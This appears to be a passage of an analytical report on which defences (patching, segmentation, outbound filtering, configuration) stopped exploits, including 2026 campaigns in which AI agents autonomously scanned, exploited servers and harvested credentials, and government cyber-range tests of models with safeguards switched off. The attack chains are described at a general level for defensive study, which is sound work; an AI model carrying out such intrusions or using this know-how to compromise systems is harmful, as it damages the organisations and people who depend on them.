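The researchers tried exploits for four old flaws. Three of the exploits, each for an unrelated flaw, failed if the vulnerable program lacked permission to start a command shell, the program through which users type instructions to the system. Blocking one incoming port stopped two of the four, including one that also needed the shell.

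Removing helper programs worked less well because two of the exploits could use any of several common tools to connect back to the attacker, so a defender would have to remove all of them. The ORs in FFmpeg's formulas create the same problem.

Deleting a particular security library stopped one exploit, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. No administrator would delete a security library as a defence, and the next update might well put it back. Some of the failures in the Swedish test may have had similarly accidental causes.

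Four flaws on one deliberately weak machine can't give a general rate, and two of the four were backdoors that someone had planted in the software, which is not how most flaws arise. Autosploit also finds only the conditions that a particular exploit needs. Another attacker could write an exploit that doesn't need a command shell, and the restriction that stopped three attacks in the test wouldn't stop it. PatchLens finds conditions that any exploit for the flaw needs, so no exploit for the SCTP flaw can work on a kernel that doesn't contain SCTP.

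## What segmentation and outbound filtering stop

On Autosploit's test machine, blocking outgoing connections would probably have worked better than removing helper programs one by one, because those programs all need a connection to reach the attacker. The same block can also stop attacks through many unrelated flaws.

### Where each control acts

A network rule can keep an attacker from running anything on an organisation's machines, or it can limit what the attacker does after taking over one of them. Which it does depends mostly on the connections it covers.

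| Control | Connections it limits | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound restriction | From the internet to the organisation's machines | Prevents entry |
| Segmentation | Between machines inside the organisation | Limits how far an intruder spreads |
| Outbound filtering | From the organisation's machines to the internet | Limits remote control and data theft, and sometimes prevents entry |

Suppose an online shop's web server needs to reach a customer database and a payment company. Inbound restriction can't keep strangers away from the server, because customers need to reach it. Segmentation can let the server reach the database but not the payroll system, and outbound filtering can limit its outside connections to the payment company. An intruder on the server would then be cut off from payroll and would have trouble sending stolen data out, but could still read every customer record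 the server can read.

### The Log4j claim

Outbound filtering prevents entry when the exploit itself needs an outgoing connection. The best-known case is the flaw in the logging library Log4j, which attackers began exploiting in December 2021. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's joint paper, outbound filtering "blocked every public log4j exploit".

Outbound filtering could plausibly have stopped the common attacks on Log4j, which treated some of the text it logged as an instruction to look something up elsewhere. An attacker who got the right text into a log could make the server connect to a machine the attacker controlled, then load and run code from it. Chariot Solutions' *Using Cloud Deployments To Mitigate Log4Shell and Similar Vulnerabilities* says the exploit works only if the server can make that connection. Cloud providers offer several ways to prevent it, such as placing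 the server on a private network with no internet access.

Outbound filtering also covered machines that inbound restriction missed. A public web server may pass a visitor's text to a second machine deeper in the network, which logs it. Strangers cannot connect to that second machine, but their text can still reach it and trigger the flaw. The second machine would then connect to the attacker, and only an outbound rule would stop that connection.

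The nearest thing to a documented exception is in *Log4j Update*, by the security testing firm Praetorian. It describes a client's system that Praetorian's staff knew was vulnerable but that never answered their probes because outbound filtering blocked the responses. Praetorian judged that a real attacker willing to try more aggressive methods would probably succeed. That is an expert's opinion, not a record of a break-in, so it doesn't refute the claim.

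The word "every" is doubtful for other reasons too. Many networks block a server's connections to the internet but still answer its DNS queries (requests to turn a name into an address), which the company's own DNS server forwards to the outside. An attacker can use these queries to leak small pieces of data from a server that seems cut off. About a week after the original flaw, Apache disclosed a related one, CVE-2021-45105, that let an attacker crash some programs without any outgoing connection.

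A strict outbound filter, one that allows only a short list of destinations, stopped the common exploits that took over servers, but it would be too strong to say that it stopped every exploit. A loose filter that blocks a few known bad addresses would have done much less, because attackers can easily move to new addresses.

In *Comment on Log4j vulnerability*, Reuven Harrison (2021) recommended letting each server connect only to the destinations the business requires. He said that blocking connections is easy but deciding which ones to allow is tough. Harrison has a commercial interest in this claim, because he is the chief technology officer of Tufin, which sells software for managing firewall rules. But he is surely right that few companies know every connection their servers legitimately make.

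In Praetorian's case, the filter also made a vulnerable machine look safe to a scanner that waits for a response. An owner who trusted that scan would leave the flaw unpatched, and the machine would become exploitable as soon as somebody loosened the filter.

### WannaCry and the NHS

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself between Windows computers. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS). The attack is useful for comparing patching with firewalls because Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, examined both in its *Investigation* (2017).

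WannaCry infected 34 of England's 236 hospital and other NHS trusts and locked them out of devices. It also infected 595 GP practices. All the infected organisations were running Windows systems that were either unpatched or no longer supported. The watchdog, relying largely on the NHS's own technical body, NHS Digital, describes three measures that would have helped:

| Measure | What it would have protected | Limits |
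|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's March 2017 patch | Windows 7 machines, which were most of those infected | Microsoft released no patch for the older Windows XP until after the attack |
| Managing the firewalls that face the internet | The organisation, whether or not it had patched | WannaCry also travelled over the network that links NHS sites |
| Isolating Windows XP devices | Old computers and equipment such as MRI scanners | Staff might have had to work around the missing connections by hand |

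Most of these organisations could have protected themselves by either patching or adding a firewall rule, and most had about two months to do so. NHS Digital had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April. GP practices, at least, could patch quickly when they had to, since 3,486 of them (44%) had the necessary patches by the Sunday evening after the attack.

WannaCry exploited the Windows service for sharing files within an organisation. A hospital has little reason to offer that service to the internet, so blocking it at the firewall would have caused little disruption. But the National Audit Office judged the firewall's effect after the event, and nobody tested it. A firewall that blocked the public internet but allowed traffic from the network linking NHS sites might still have let WannaCry in from another NHS trust.

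Isolation also caused disruption when organisations improvised it. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected, which was more than the number infected. Some had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative, and some had disconnected from the NHS network. Others couldn't get patient records because they shared systems with an infected trust. A hospital that had already divided its network could have cut off one part and kept using the rest.

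Outbound filtering could even have made the damage from WannaCry worse. Before locking a machine, WannaCry tried to contact a web address and stopped if it got a response. A researcher made the address respond on the evening of 12 May, so some machines infected after that stayed usable. A machine behind a strict outbound filter couldn't have reached the address, and WannaCry would have locked it. This quirk of one piece of ransomware is not a reason to leave outgoing connections open in general.

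WannaCry also had only one way to spread, so closing that route was enough to stop it spreading. A human intruder or an AI agent that finds one route closed can look for another, so WannaCry was an easier test of firewalls than those attackers would be.

### Tests with human attackers

Illumio, which sells segmentation software, has run two tests with Bishop Fox, a firm that companies hire to attack their own systems. Illumio (2020) reports that segmentation slowed the attackers by up to 22 times in the earlier test, depending on network size and how strict the rules were.

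Slowing an attacker helps only if responders act in the time gained. With the largest slowdown Illumio reported, 22 times, an intrusion that would take one hour on an open network would take 22 hours. Responders who took 19 hours to start, as those at the Dutch vulnerability institute did, would have only about three hours left to stop the attacker. A typical slowdown would presumably be smaller.

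The later test imitated a ransomware attack. One Bishop Fox consultant attacked and another defended, in four scenarios that Illumio describes:

1. The defender had only tools for detecting the attack.
2. The defender could also use segmentation to respond once the attack had started.
3. Segmentation rules already blocked the network ports that ransomware commonly uses.
4. Segmentation rules already limited each application to the connections it needed.

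In Illumio's *New Bishop Fox Emulation Uses Zero Trust Segmentation to Stop Ransomware Attacks* (2022), testers recorded whether they could stop the attack, how long that took, how many machines the ransomware infected, and how many of the attacker's techniques ran. The main result is that segmentation stopped the spread in 10 minutes, nearly four times faster than detection and response alone, implying that the latter took just under 40 minutes.

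A strength of this design is that it changed the segmentation while keeping the kind of attack much the same, which few other tests do. But it had one attacker and one defender, so a half-hour gap could partly reflect how those two people worked. They may also have learned from one scenario to the next. The third scenario especially favours the product, because rules that block the ports ransomware usually uses will stop an imitation of typical ransomware.

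eSecurity Planet's *Zero Trust Speeds Ransomware Response, Illumio-Bishop Fox Test Finds* (2022) reports on a test that Illumio paid for of its own product. Segmentation probably slowed the attack, as expected, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### AI agents on simulated networks

The most informative tests of agents come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges that imitate company networks and lets a model attack them without human help.

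AISI's earlier ranges were easy targets. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

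In both ranges, the model started with access to the network. Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI also arranged the flaws as a chain from the first machine to the last, so there was always a way through. Such tests measure whether a model can follow an existing route, but not how often segmentation leaves it without one.

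Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, tested 18 models on a network with some defences. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full administrative control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen scored each model from network traffic, machine logs and an intrusion detection system, which is more reliable than using the model's own report of success. But the models had no supporting software, which a real attacker would add, so the 17 failures are weak evidence that the defences would hold.

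AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much closer to a hardened network. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. It has no deliberately planted attack route. Its fictional company has separate Windows account systems for corporate work, management and research, so an administrator of one is not automatically an administrator of the others. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection software, which detects and blocks suspicious activity.

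The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, starting without any company login. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers of runs:

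| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

At first sight, this counts strongly against segmentation. In the British tests that ASD cited in April, models often needed a person's help to get past a segmented network. The models that beat Zero Energy did so without help, and they built or repaired their own tools when existing ones failed.

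But the result doesn't properly test the network's outer divisions, because one of them was broken. AISI had intended the models to break into an outward-facing machine before they could reach anything important. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, a mistake in the router's configuration let the attacking machine pass its traffic off as coming from inside the network. The models could then reach the protected services directly, though they still had to defeat them, which was hard.

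The network had a hole that its builders had not intended, which makes the result a weaker test of good segmentation but a more realistic test of ordinary segmentation. The hole existed even though specialists had spent months on the network, which was small and had none of the old equipment found in a real company's. A large company's network has far more rules and usually gets less scrutiny.

Zorz lists several other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions might have refused the task. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because the set didn't work well on simulated machines. Zero Energy was neither fully patched nor fully hardened, and nobody can tell from the results which omission mattered more.

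The most important limitation may be that no person or AI responded to alerts from the endpoint protection, which ran automatically. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive team plenty of time to disconnect a machine. With a team as slow as the Dutch institute's, the median run would still have finished before anyone acted.

AISI compared different models on the same network, so its results don't isolate the effect of segmentation. Comparing The Last Ones with Zero Energy doesn't isolate it either, because almost everything about the two ranges differs. A better experiment would run one model on Zero Energy as it stands, then with the router fixed, then with a team responding to alerts. If the success rate dropped from 12 in 12 to 2 in 12 once the router worked, segmentation would look very valuable. If only the time and cost of the attack went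 up, segmentation would look more like a way to delay attackers.

On the day AISI published, without waiting for that experiment, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The router fault is a good reason to do both, since an organisation can't be sure that its barriers work as designed.

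### How complete real segmentation is

There is no reliable count of how many organisations have segmentation that would stop an intruder. The closest figure comes from a survey by Akamai, which sells segmentation software. In 2023, 30% of the companies surveyed had segmented more than two critical areas of their business, up from 25% in 2021. Another 44% had started a segmentation project at least two years earlier, which Akamai takes as a sign that the work has stalled.

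The survey also found that companies with six segmented areas took 4 hours to stop a ransomware attack completely, compared with 15 hours for companies with one. Segmentation probably explains some of that difference, but companies that segment six areas are also likely to have more security staff and better monitoring, which would speed up their response anyway. The number of segmented areas also doesn't show whether the rules between them work.

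Even correct rules leave some routes open, because machines have to exchange data. Suppose a company divides 100 machines into ten groups of ten, so that an intruder on one machine can reach nine others instead of 99. If a backup server can connect to all 100 machines, and each of them can connect to it, an intruder who takes over that server can then reach every machine without breaking any rules. Outbound filtering has the same weakness if an attacker can use a service that the filter allows, such as a popular file-storage site.

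How often attackers find such a route is also unknown. Companies investigate and publish the intrusions that spread, while an intruder who gets stuck on one machine may leave without anyone noticing. Public incident reports therefore probably make segmentation look less effective than it is. Vendors' tests probably overstate its effectiveness, because the testers set up the product carefully just before the attack.

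Defenders can at least look for the gaps themselves. AISI spent two weeks using several AI models to search a test copy of its cloud research platform for configuration mistakes, and it found and fixed several real ones. A company could run the same kind of search on its firewall rules after every major change, when new mistakes are most likely.

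## What stopped AI-run attacks in 2026, and what did not

AISI's models attacked a network that nobody depended on. In 2026, criminals and spies also ran agents against real organisations, and a few left their logs where researchers could read them. Those logs sometimes record why an attempt failed, information that counts of exploited flaws don't include.

### An agent in search of an open form

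The clearest record comes from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It obtained the working files of a Chinese-speaking attacker who sent orders over Telegram to an agent called Hermes, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one session on 7 May 2026, the agent picked its own targets, downloaded published exploits and tried them. The files contain no instructions from the attacker after the initial task.

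The agent started with Langflow, a tool for building automated workflows around AI models. The flaw it chose has a CVSS severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but an attacker can use it only if the server logs visitors in automatically or the attacker has the identifier of a public workflow. The agent scanned 84 Langflow servers listed by a search engine for internet-connected machines and found one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because automatic login was off and the agent had no public workflow to use.

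Unit 42's account describes one vulnerable server, but the agent's note, which Unit 42 reproduces, records the same problem on "all three Langflow" targets. Either way, settings explain at most three of the 84 failures. Some of the other owners had probably patched, and some servers may have been offline, but the logs don't show whether either happened.

The agent then compared ten families of products and chose n8n, another workflow tool, citing the popularity of the published exploit and the flaw's maximum CVSS score of 10. There were also 647,017 n8n systems on the internet to target, 25,209 of them in China.

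The CVSS score was misleading because the exploit needed an n8n server where somebody had built a file upload form and left it open to people who hadn't logged in. CVSS scores assume the vulnerable setting, so attackers and defenders who set priorities by score can both waste effort.

The agent sampled about 100 Chinese addresses and probed roughly 40 of them. Most didn't respond. Three ran vulnerable versions, and one of those had three forms, all of which required a login. The agent only then went back to the exploit code and noted that it needed a public form. It scanned more than 50 further targets and found no public form. The record ends there, with no break-in.

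The agent couldn't get into those three n8n servers, even though their owners hadn't installed the patches. The owners may not have hardened anything on purpose. Some may never have built the form the exploit needed, like the Tomcat administrators who never changed the write setting. Somebody could also conceivably write another exploit that works without a form.

Unit 42 concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow", because targets with weaker settings would have been open to the same attack. Its parent company sells protection against such attacks, so Unit 42 has an interest in stressing how close the agent came. But arithmetic supports the warning. If one in 500 of the Chinese n8n servers ran a vulnerable version and had an open form, about 50 would have been exploitable, yet an agent that tried 90 servers at random would have missed all 50 about five times in six. The agent could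 therefore have failed even if dozens of servers were open to its attack.

### What the same attacker did by hand

The attacker had more success working manually than with the agent. They took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a gateway that controls access to company networks and applications. They also ran commands on 11 servers hosting Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. They targeted nine Tomcat servers and three Windows VPN endpoints too, but Unit 42 didn't confirm that any of those attacks worked.

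The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets across both methods and had 14 confirmed successes, a rate of about 3%. The true rate could be higher or lower because the attacker also attacked a batch of machines from a list they later deleted.

This doesn't show that people are better at exploitation than agents, because the attacker used different flaws by hand. A person who tried the n8n exploit on the same three servers would have faced the same logins. More of the NetScaler and Marimo targets presumably met the conditions for the exploits used there. A fairer comparison would give the agent the NetScaler exploit and the same list of addresses.

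The NetScaler flaw, like the one in Ivanti's VPN gateway, was in the device meant to keep attackers out. It leaked data from the device's memory, and the attacker searched that data for cookies that prove a user has already logged in. An intruder with one of these cookies may be able to get past a login requirement without knowing a password.

One exploit in the collection, for Palo Alto Networks' own firewall software, would have failed against any server because its author had left in placeholder values instead of working ones. The attacker downloaded it but never ran it.

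### Four days to patch PaperCut

The largest documented campaign of the year targeted PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker published an advisory about two flaws that together let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server without logging in. It released emergency patches the same day, but attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

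GreyNoise, a company that runs a network of decoy sensors, followed one attacker who began work on 31 August and who probably speaks Russian. This is how the campaign went, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the software |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's Windows domain |
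| 1 September, 08:30 | Hundreds of agents start the main campaign and enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | The last observed break-in, bringing the total to 440 servers |

A Windows domain manages accounts and permissions across an organisation, so whoever controls it controls nearly everything. The 440 servers belonged to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries, and 204 of the servers were in education.

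People still had some part in this campaign. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which describes it from files on the attacker's server, calls it "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". GreyNoise told SC Media that the great majority of tasks ran autonomously, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Both accounts can be true if a person chose the flaw and the goal and the agents carried out most of the tasks.

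Patching would have stopped this attacker at all of those servers. The advisory came out on a Thursday, and the first break-in was the following Monday evening. Organisations that installed the patch on Friday were safe from the campaign, as were most of those that installed it on Monday morning. A three-day deadline like CISA's would have expired on Sunday, the day before the first break-in.

Keeping the server off the public internet would have worked too, and unlike the patch, it could have been in place for years. Blackpoint Cyber recommends both. A school that wants staff and pupils to print from home can offer that through a VPN instead of accepting connections from anyone.

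A third defence, a web application firewall that inspects requests before they reach a website, may have stopped one attack. On the afternoon of 1 September, the attacker failed against a PaperCut server behind Cloudflare's firewall. GreyNoise cites this as evidence that basic hardening still matters against attackers who use AI. The evidence is thin because GreyNoise says only that the attacker believed the server was vulnerable, and its owner may already have patched it. It is also unclear how many of the 440 compromised servers had a similar firewall.

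### From a print server to the whole network

According to GreyNoise, the attacker's agents harvested credentials from 280 of the 440 servers they broke into and took operating system or domain secrets from 147, but gained full control of the domain at only 12 organisations.

The attacker didn't follow up on every victim straight away, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often internal defences worked. At some organisations, several days passed after the break-in only because the attacker hadn't taken the next step. Where the attacker did gain control of the domain, it took between 5 and 144 minutes.

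The timing also suggests that the attacker did not follow up on many of the later break-ins. GreyNoise's timeline appears to show that the attacker entered 78 organisations in the first hour of the main campaign and took control of the domain in 8 of them, or about one in ten. The remaining 360 or so break-ins led to only three more domain takeovers, excluding the Australian organisation from the day before. The later victims are unlikely to have been twelve times better defended, although the attacker may have reached the easiest ones first.

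Some attempts to go further failed. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker's records on 3 September listed 398 organisations as candidates for further work on their domains and marked 367 of them as failed or incomplete. That label does not distinguish organisations whose defences held from those the attacker had not yet got to.

GreyNoise found three routes from the print server to the domain:

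- The organisation hadn't installed the patches for two Windows flaws from 2021.
- A powerful account had left its credentials on the print server, where the attacker could collect and reuse them.
- PaperCut was running on the domain controller, the server that manages the domain, or under an account that could administer the domain.

The first failure was a missing patch, about five years overdue. The other two were poor configuration, which no Windows patch would have fixed. In the last case, the attacker already had the necessary privileges on getting in and didn't need to exploit another flaw. GreyNoise doesn't say how many of the 12 organisations were compromised in each way, so we can't tell from these cases which kind of failure was more common.

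Tomcat's default kept intruders out, but PaperCut's defaults made things worse. On Windows, PaperCut runs with full system privileges unless someone changes that, which gave intruders complete control of the machine. Organisations also usually connect it to the domain.

All three routes began with the same unpatched server, so the PaperCut patch alone would have stopped this attacker. The configuration changes would have mattered most to organisations that were late to install the patch, and they would help again the next time someone finds a flaw in PaperCut.

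### Why 291 attempts failed

Blackpoint Cyber recovered the attacker's own breakdown of 291 failed targets from 1 September. The log does not list any defences, so the last column below gives only possible explanations.

| What went wrong for the attacker | Targets | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit reached its final stage, but the expected output never appeared | 161 | A fault in the exploit, security software, an unusual setup |
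| Code ran, but the attacker couldn't create an administrator account | 60 | Limited privileges, no domain, not a Windows machine |
| The server rejected a change to PaperCut's settings | 56 | A patch, a different version, an unusual setup |
| No answer in time | 12 | A slow network, a firewall |
| Other | 2 | No PaperCut page, a dropped connection |

The attacker ran code on the 60 in the second row, so they weren't safe. "Failure" means only that the attacker didn't achieve every goal.

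In the log, 19 of those 60 cases failed because Windows denied access, which is what an administrator would hope to see after cutting PaperCut's privileges. At least 17 machines couldn't reach the domain the attacker expected, seven weren't running Windows, and the rest failed for assorted reasons. So the failures that look most like deliberate hardening are 19 of 291, or about 7%, and even some of those may have had another cause.

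Hardening may have stopped more than 7% of attempts, because the 161 failures in the top row could include many more that it blocked. The attacker had also filtered out unreachable servers before this stage, so an organisation that had taken PaperCut off the internet would not have appeared in the log.

Several barriers were temporary. Endpoint protection software blocked some of the attacker's helper programs, so later versions collected less data and needed fewer large transfers. Some servers accepted only encrypted connections, which the tools didn't handle properly at first. After a fix, the attacker completed the attack on eight more servers. Better code could overcome these barriers, but it would not have worked on a server with the patch installed.

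### ARTEX and old mistakes

The PaperCut attacker assembled their own tools. Other attackers used ARTEX, a ready-made framework that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. In *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), Cisco Talos explains that an operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal, a planning agent divides the work into tasks, and other agents carry them out and record their findings in a shared map. ARTEX's developer intended it for authorised security tests, but by August attackers were using it against manufacturers, banks, governments and hospitals, according to an FBI notice reported in gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026).

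The best-described case is a campaign that the security company CrowdStrike attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, chip makers and telecommunications companies, beginning on 17 October. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins followed by further activity at nine of them. A human operator set the direction and stepped in at important points.

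The conditions that the agents exploited were mostly old configuration problems:

- One organisation's systems accepted login messages without a valid signature. The agents combined this with a software flaw to obtain a cloud role that could give orders to thousands of machines.
- Another organisation ran a service for managing its applications that required no login.
- A third hadn't changed a set of authentication keys since 2022. The operator had an old copy, and the agent used it to read people's email.

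A patch might have broken the chain in the first case, but it wouldn't have fixed the missing signature check, the cloud role's excessive permissions or anything in the other two cases. CrowdStrike's recommendations, listed in *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), reflect this. They include checking signatures, limiting what cloud roles can do and changing old keys, as well as patching internet-facing equipment.

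It is much harder to say what stopped the agents elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that they pursued several routes at once and switched when one failed. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator told them to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's endpoint software. That suggests the attackers would rather avoid the software than try to defeat it, and that installing it on only some machines leaves the others exposed. However, CrowdStrike sells the software, so it has a commercial interest in publishing that instruction.

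Even the defences' failure rate is uncertain. Nine confirmed cases out of more than 200 would be under 5%, but Trent cites comments to the press that about 70% of the targets showed confirmed or moderately convincing signs of intrusion.

Patching could have done least against the September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which used two flaws that had no patch because nobody had disclosed them. Bot Mutiny, relying on another outlet's report, reports that, according to the institute, an agent acted autonomously and ARTEX was the tool. The agent went from first access to full control of the machine in 12 minutes, and the attack was detected after 19 minutes. If both times are counted from first access, the attacker already had full control at detection, so only barriers set up beforehand could have helped much.

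Google's findings from the same autumn mostly support patching. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*, reports that one framework exploited flaws that already had patches, without human input. CyberInsider reports an earlier case from Google's research in which a financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. If attackers can prepare a campaign that quickly, an organisation that waits a week to install a patch is taking a serious risk.

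### The cases side by side

| Case | Condition that decided it | Outcome | Defence that mattered, or would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, by agent (Unit 42) | Automatic login off and no public workflow | No break-in at one or three targets | The settings worked; a patch would have too |
| n8n, by agent (Unit 42) | No upload form open to strangers | No break-in, including at three vulnerable servers | Logins on forms, or having no forms; a patch would have worked too |
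| NetScaler and Marimo, by hand (Unit 42) | Vulnerable software that the attacker could reach | Data taken from 3 organisations, commands run on 11 notebook servers | A patch, if it was out in time; less exposure for Marimo |
| PaperCut, first access (GreyNoise) | Unpatched server open to the internet | 440 servers compromised | A patch within four days, or no public access |
| PaperCut behind Cloudflare (GreyNoise) | A filter in front of the server | Attack failed | The filter, unless the server was already patched |
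| PaperCut, domain control (GreyNoise) | Old Windows flaws, or too much power on the print server | 12 organisations lost their domain | Patches from 2021 on one route, configuration on two |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda (The Hacker News) | Weak login checks, an open service, old keys | Nine confirmed intrusions | Mostly configuration |
| ARTEX, Dutch institute (Bot Mutiny) | Two undisclosed flaws | Full control of a machine in 12 minutes | Barriers set up beforehand, since no patch existed |

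Row counts are a poor basis for comparing the defences. The PaperCut campaign had far more confirmed victims than all the other cases together, and a patch would have protected every one of them. Several rows also come from a single attacker's files, and a different attacker could have produced a table containing only missing patches.

Researchers know about most of these cases because an attacker made a mistake. The agent in the Langflow case exposed its owner's entire home folder by opening a file server in the wrong place. Blackpoint Cyber found the PaperCut files in a public directory, and Vapor Panda's control server was intermittently accessible to the public. *Inside ARTEX* (2026) also draws on what Check Point's researchers saw inside attackers' consoles. Attackers who secure their servers may also choose their targets better, so these cases could make it seem that a simple setting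 defeats an agent more often than it does.

The published cases are also a small sample of the activity. By early November, Check Point had identified 2,557 systems that hosted ARTEX. By December, researchers had found 8,427 exposed consoles, 7,596 of which first appeared after GitHub removed the framework, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Some consoles belong to legitimate testers, and one operator may run several. But even if only 1% belonged to attackers, that would be about 84 consoles, many more than the published cases describe.

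A few well-documented cases can still prove that something is possible. The n8n session shows that a missing form can protect an unpatched server from an agent with a published exploit. One case is enough to show this because the exploit code required the form. PaperCut shows that four days can be too long to leave an exposed server unpatched. We can't use these cases to estimate rates, such as the share of agent attacks that hardening stops.

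If someone matched the 291 targets to their PaperCut versions and settings on 1 September, Blackpoint's failure log could help distinguish the servers protected by a patch from those protected by a setting, and both from those where the attacker's code was broken. The 56 servers that rejected the settings change would be a good place to start, because patched servers should be easy to identify by version number.

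## Whether nearly free attempts wear configuration barriers down

The agent that moved from Langflow to n8n had tried only two flaws when its record ended. Its owner could have given it a list of 30, which would have made a missing upload form matter much less. How much less depends on what each extra exploit costs and whether the conditions that stop one exploit also stop the others.

### What an exploit costs

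Many flaws have no published exploit, and many published exploits don't work, so an attacker who wants to try every flaw needs new exploits for many of them. Three teams have measured what it costs to have AI agents write these exploits.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a group of AI agents that reproduces known flaws. Given a CVE number, the agents collect the public description and the patch, install the vulnerable version, write an exploit, and write a separate script to check that it works. Other agents review each stage and reject shortcuts, such as attacking a mock-up instead of the real software. CVE-GENIE produced working exploits for 428 of 841 flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. More than half of the 428 had no public proof of concept. The researchers capped each attempt at $5 and 45 minutes,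 and the agents failed on 198 flaws because they ran out of money or time, so a bigger budget would probably have raised the success rate.

The security company Quantro reports a higher rate in *The $3 Exploit* (Quantro Security, 2026). It says its agents wrote working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 flaws (72%), at a median of $2.83 and 11 minutes each. Quantro sells software for managing security risks, and its announcement promotes two tools for finding flaws that AI can exploit. According to Callahan (2026), in an article also titled *The $3 Exploit*, a partner company, Loginsoft, checked 998 of the results. Loginsoft had also supplied data for the study, so its check was not independent.

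Shaikh (2026) built FORGE, the cheapest of the three, at the software company Dynatrace. It reached at least the lowest level of success on 409 of 603 flaws taken from the CVE-GENIE set.

| System | Success rate | Cost | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | 51% | $2.77 per flaw (mean) | A checking script confirms that the exploit works |
| Quantro | 72% | $2.83 per exploit (median) | A signal chosen in advance appears |
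| FORGE | 68% | $1.50 per flaw (mean) | An AI judge sees that the attack triggered the flaw |

The prices aren't quite comparable. If the two means include failed attempts, as their wording suggests, a working exploit cost about $5.44 with CVE-GENIE and $2.21 with FORGE. Quantro's median seems to cover only the exploits that worked, and a few very expensive ones would barely change a median.

None of this changes the overall conclusion, because an attacker pays to write an exploit only once and can then send it to any number of servers. At Quantro's median price, exploits for 30 flaws would cost about $85, or less than 9 cents per target if used against 1,000 targets. Finding those targets and adapting the exploits to them would cost extra.

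### Who sets up the target

The agents in all three studies attacked machines that had been set up for the purpose by agents on their own side.

CVE-GENIE attacks real software, but its agents build each project "in a way that allows the exploit to be executed", according to *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper for a conference in November. To attack a flaw in the web application Lunary, for instance, the agents installed a database, chose its password, started the server and confirmed that the vulnerable function answered requests from anyone. There was no firewall or login gateway in front of it.

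FORGE's targets are even easier to attack. Its agents write a small web application around the real vulnerable package. They make it display its error messages, fill it with user records worth stealing, and run the vulnerable code without a sandbox to limit what it can do. The applications have no logins and no web application firewall. Shaikh acknowledges that a successful attack on one "says nothing about whether the same attack would succeed against a hardened deployment".

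FORGE's failures also had little to do with defences. Of the 194 failures, 179 happened before any attack began, because the agents could not build and start the target. They triggered the flaw in 409 of the 424 targets they did start, or 96%. The 68% success rate therefore mainly measures how often the agents could build a working test application, which they did far more reliably in PHP than in Rust. It also rests on a generous definition of success. In 81 of the 409 successes the agents only triggered the flaw, and in 33 they took full control.

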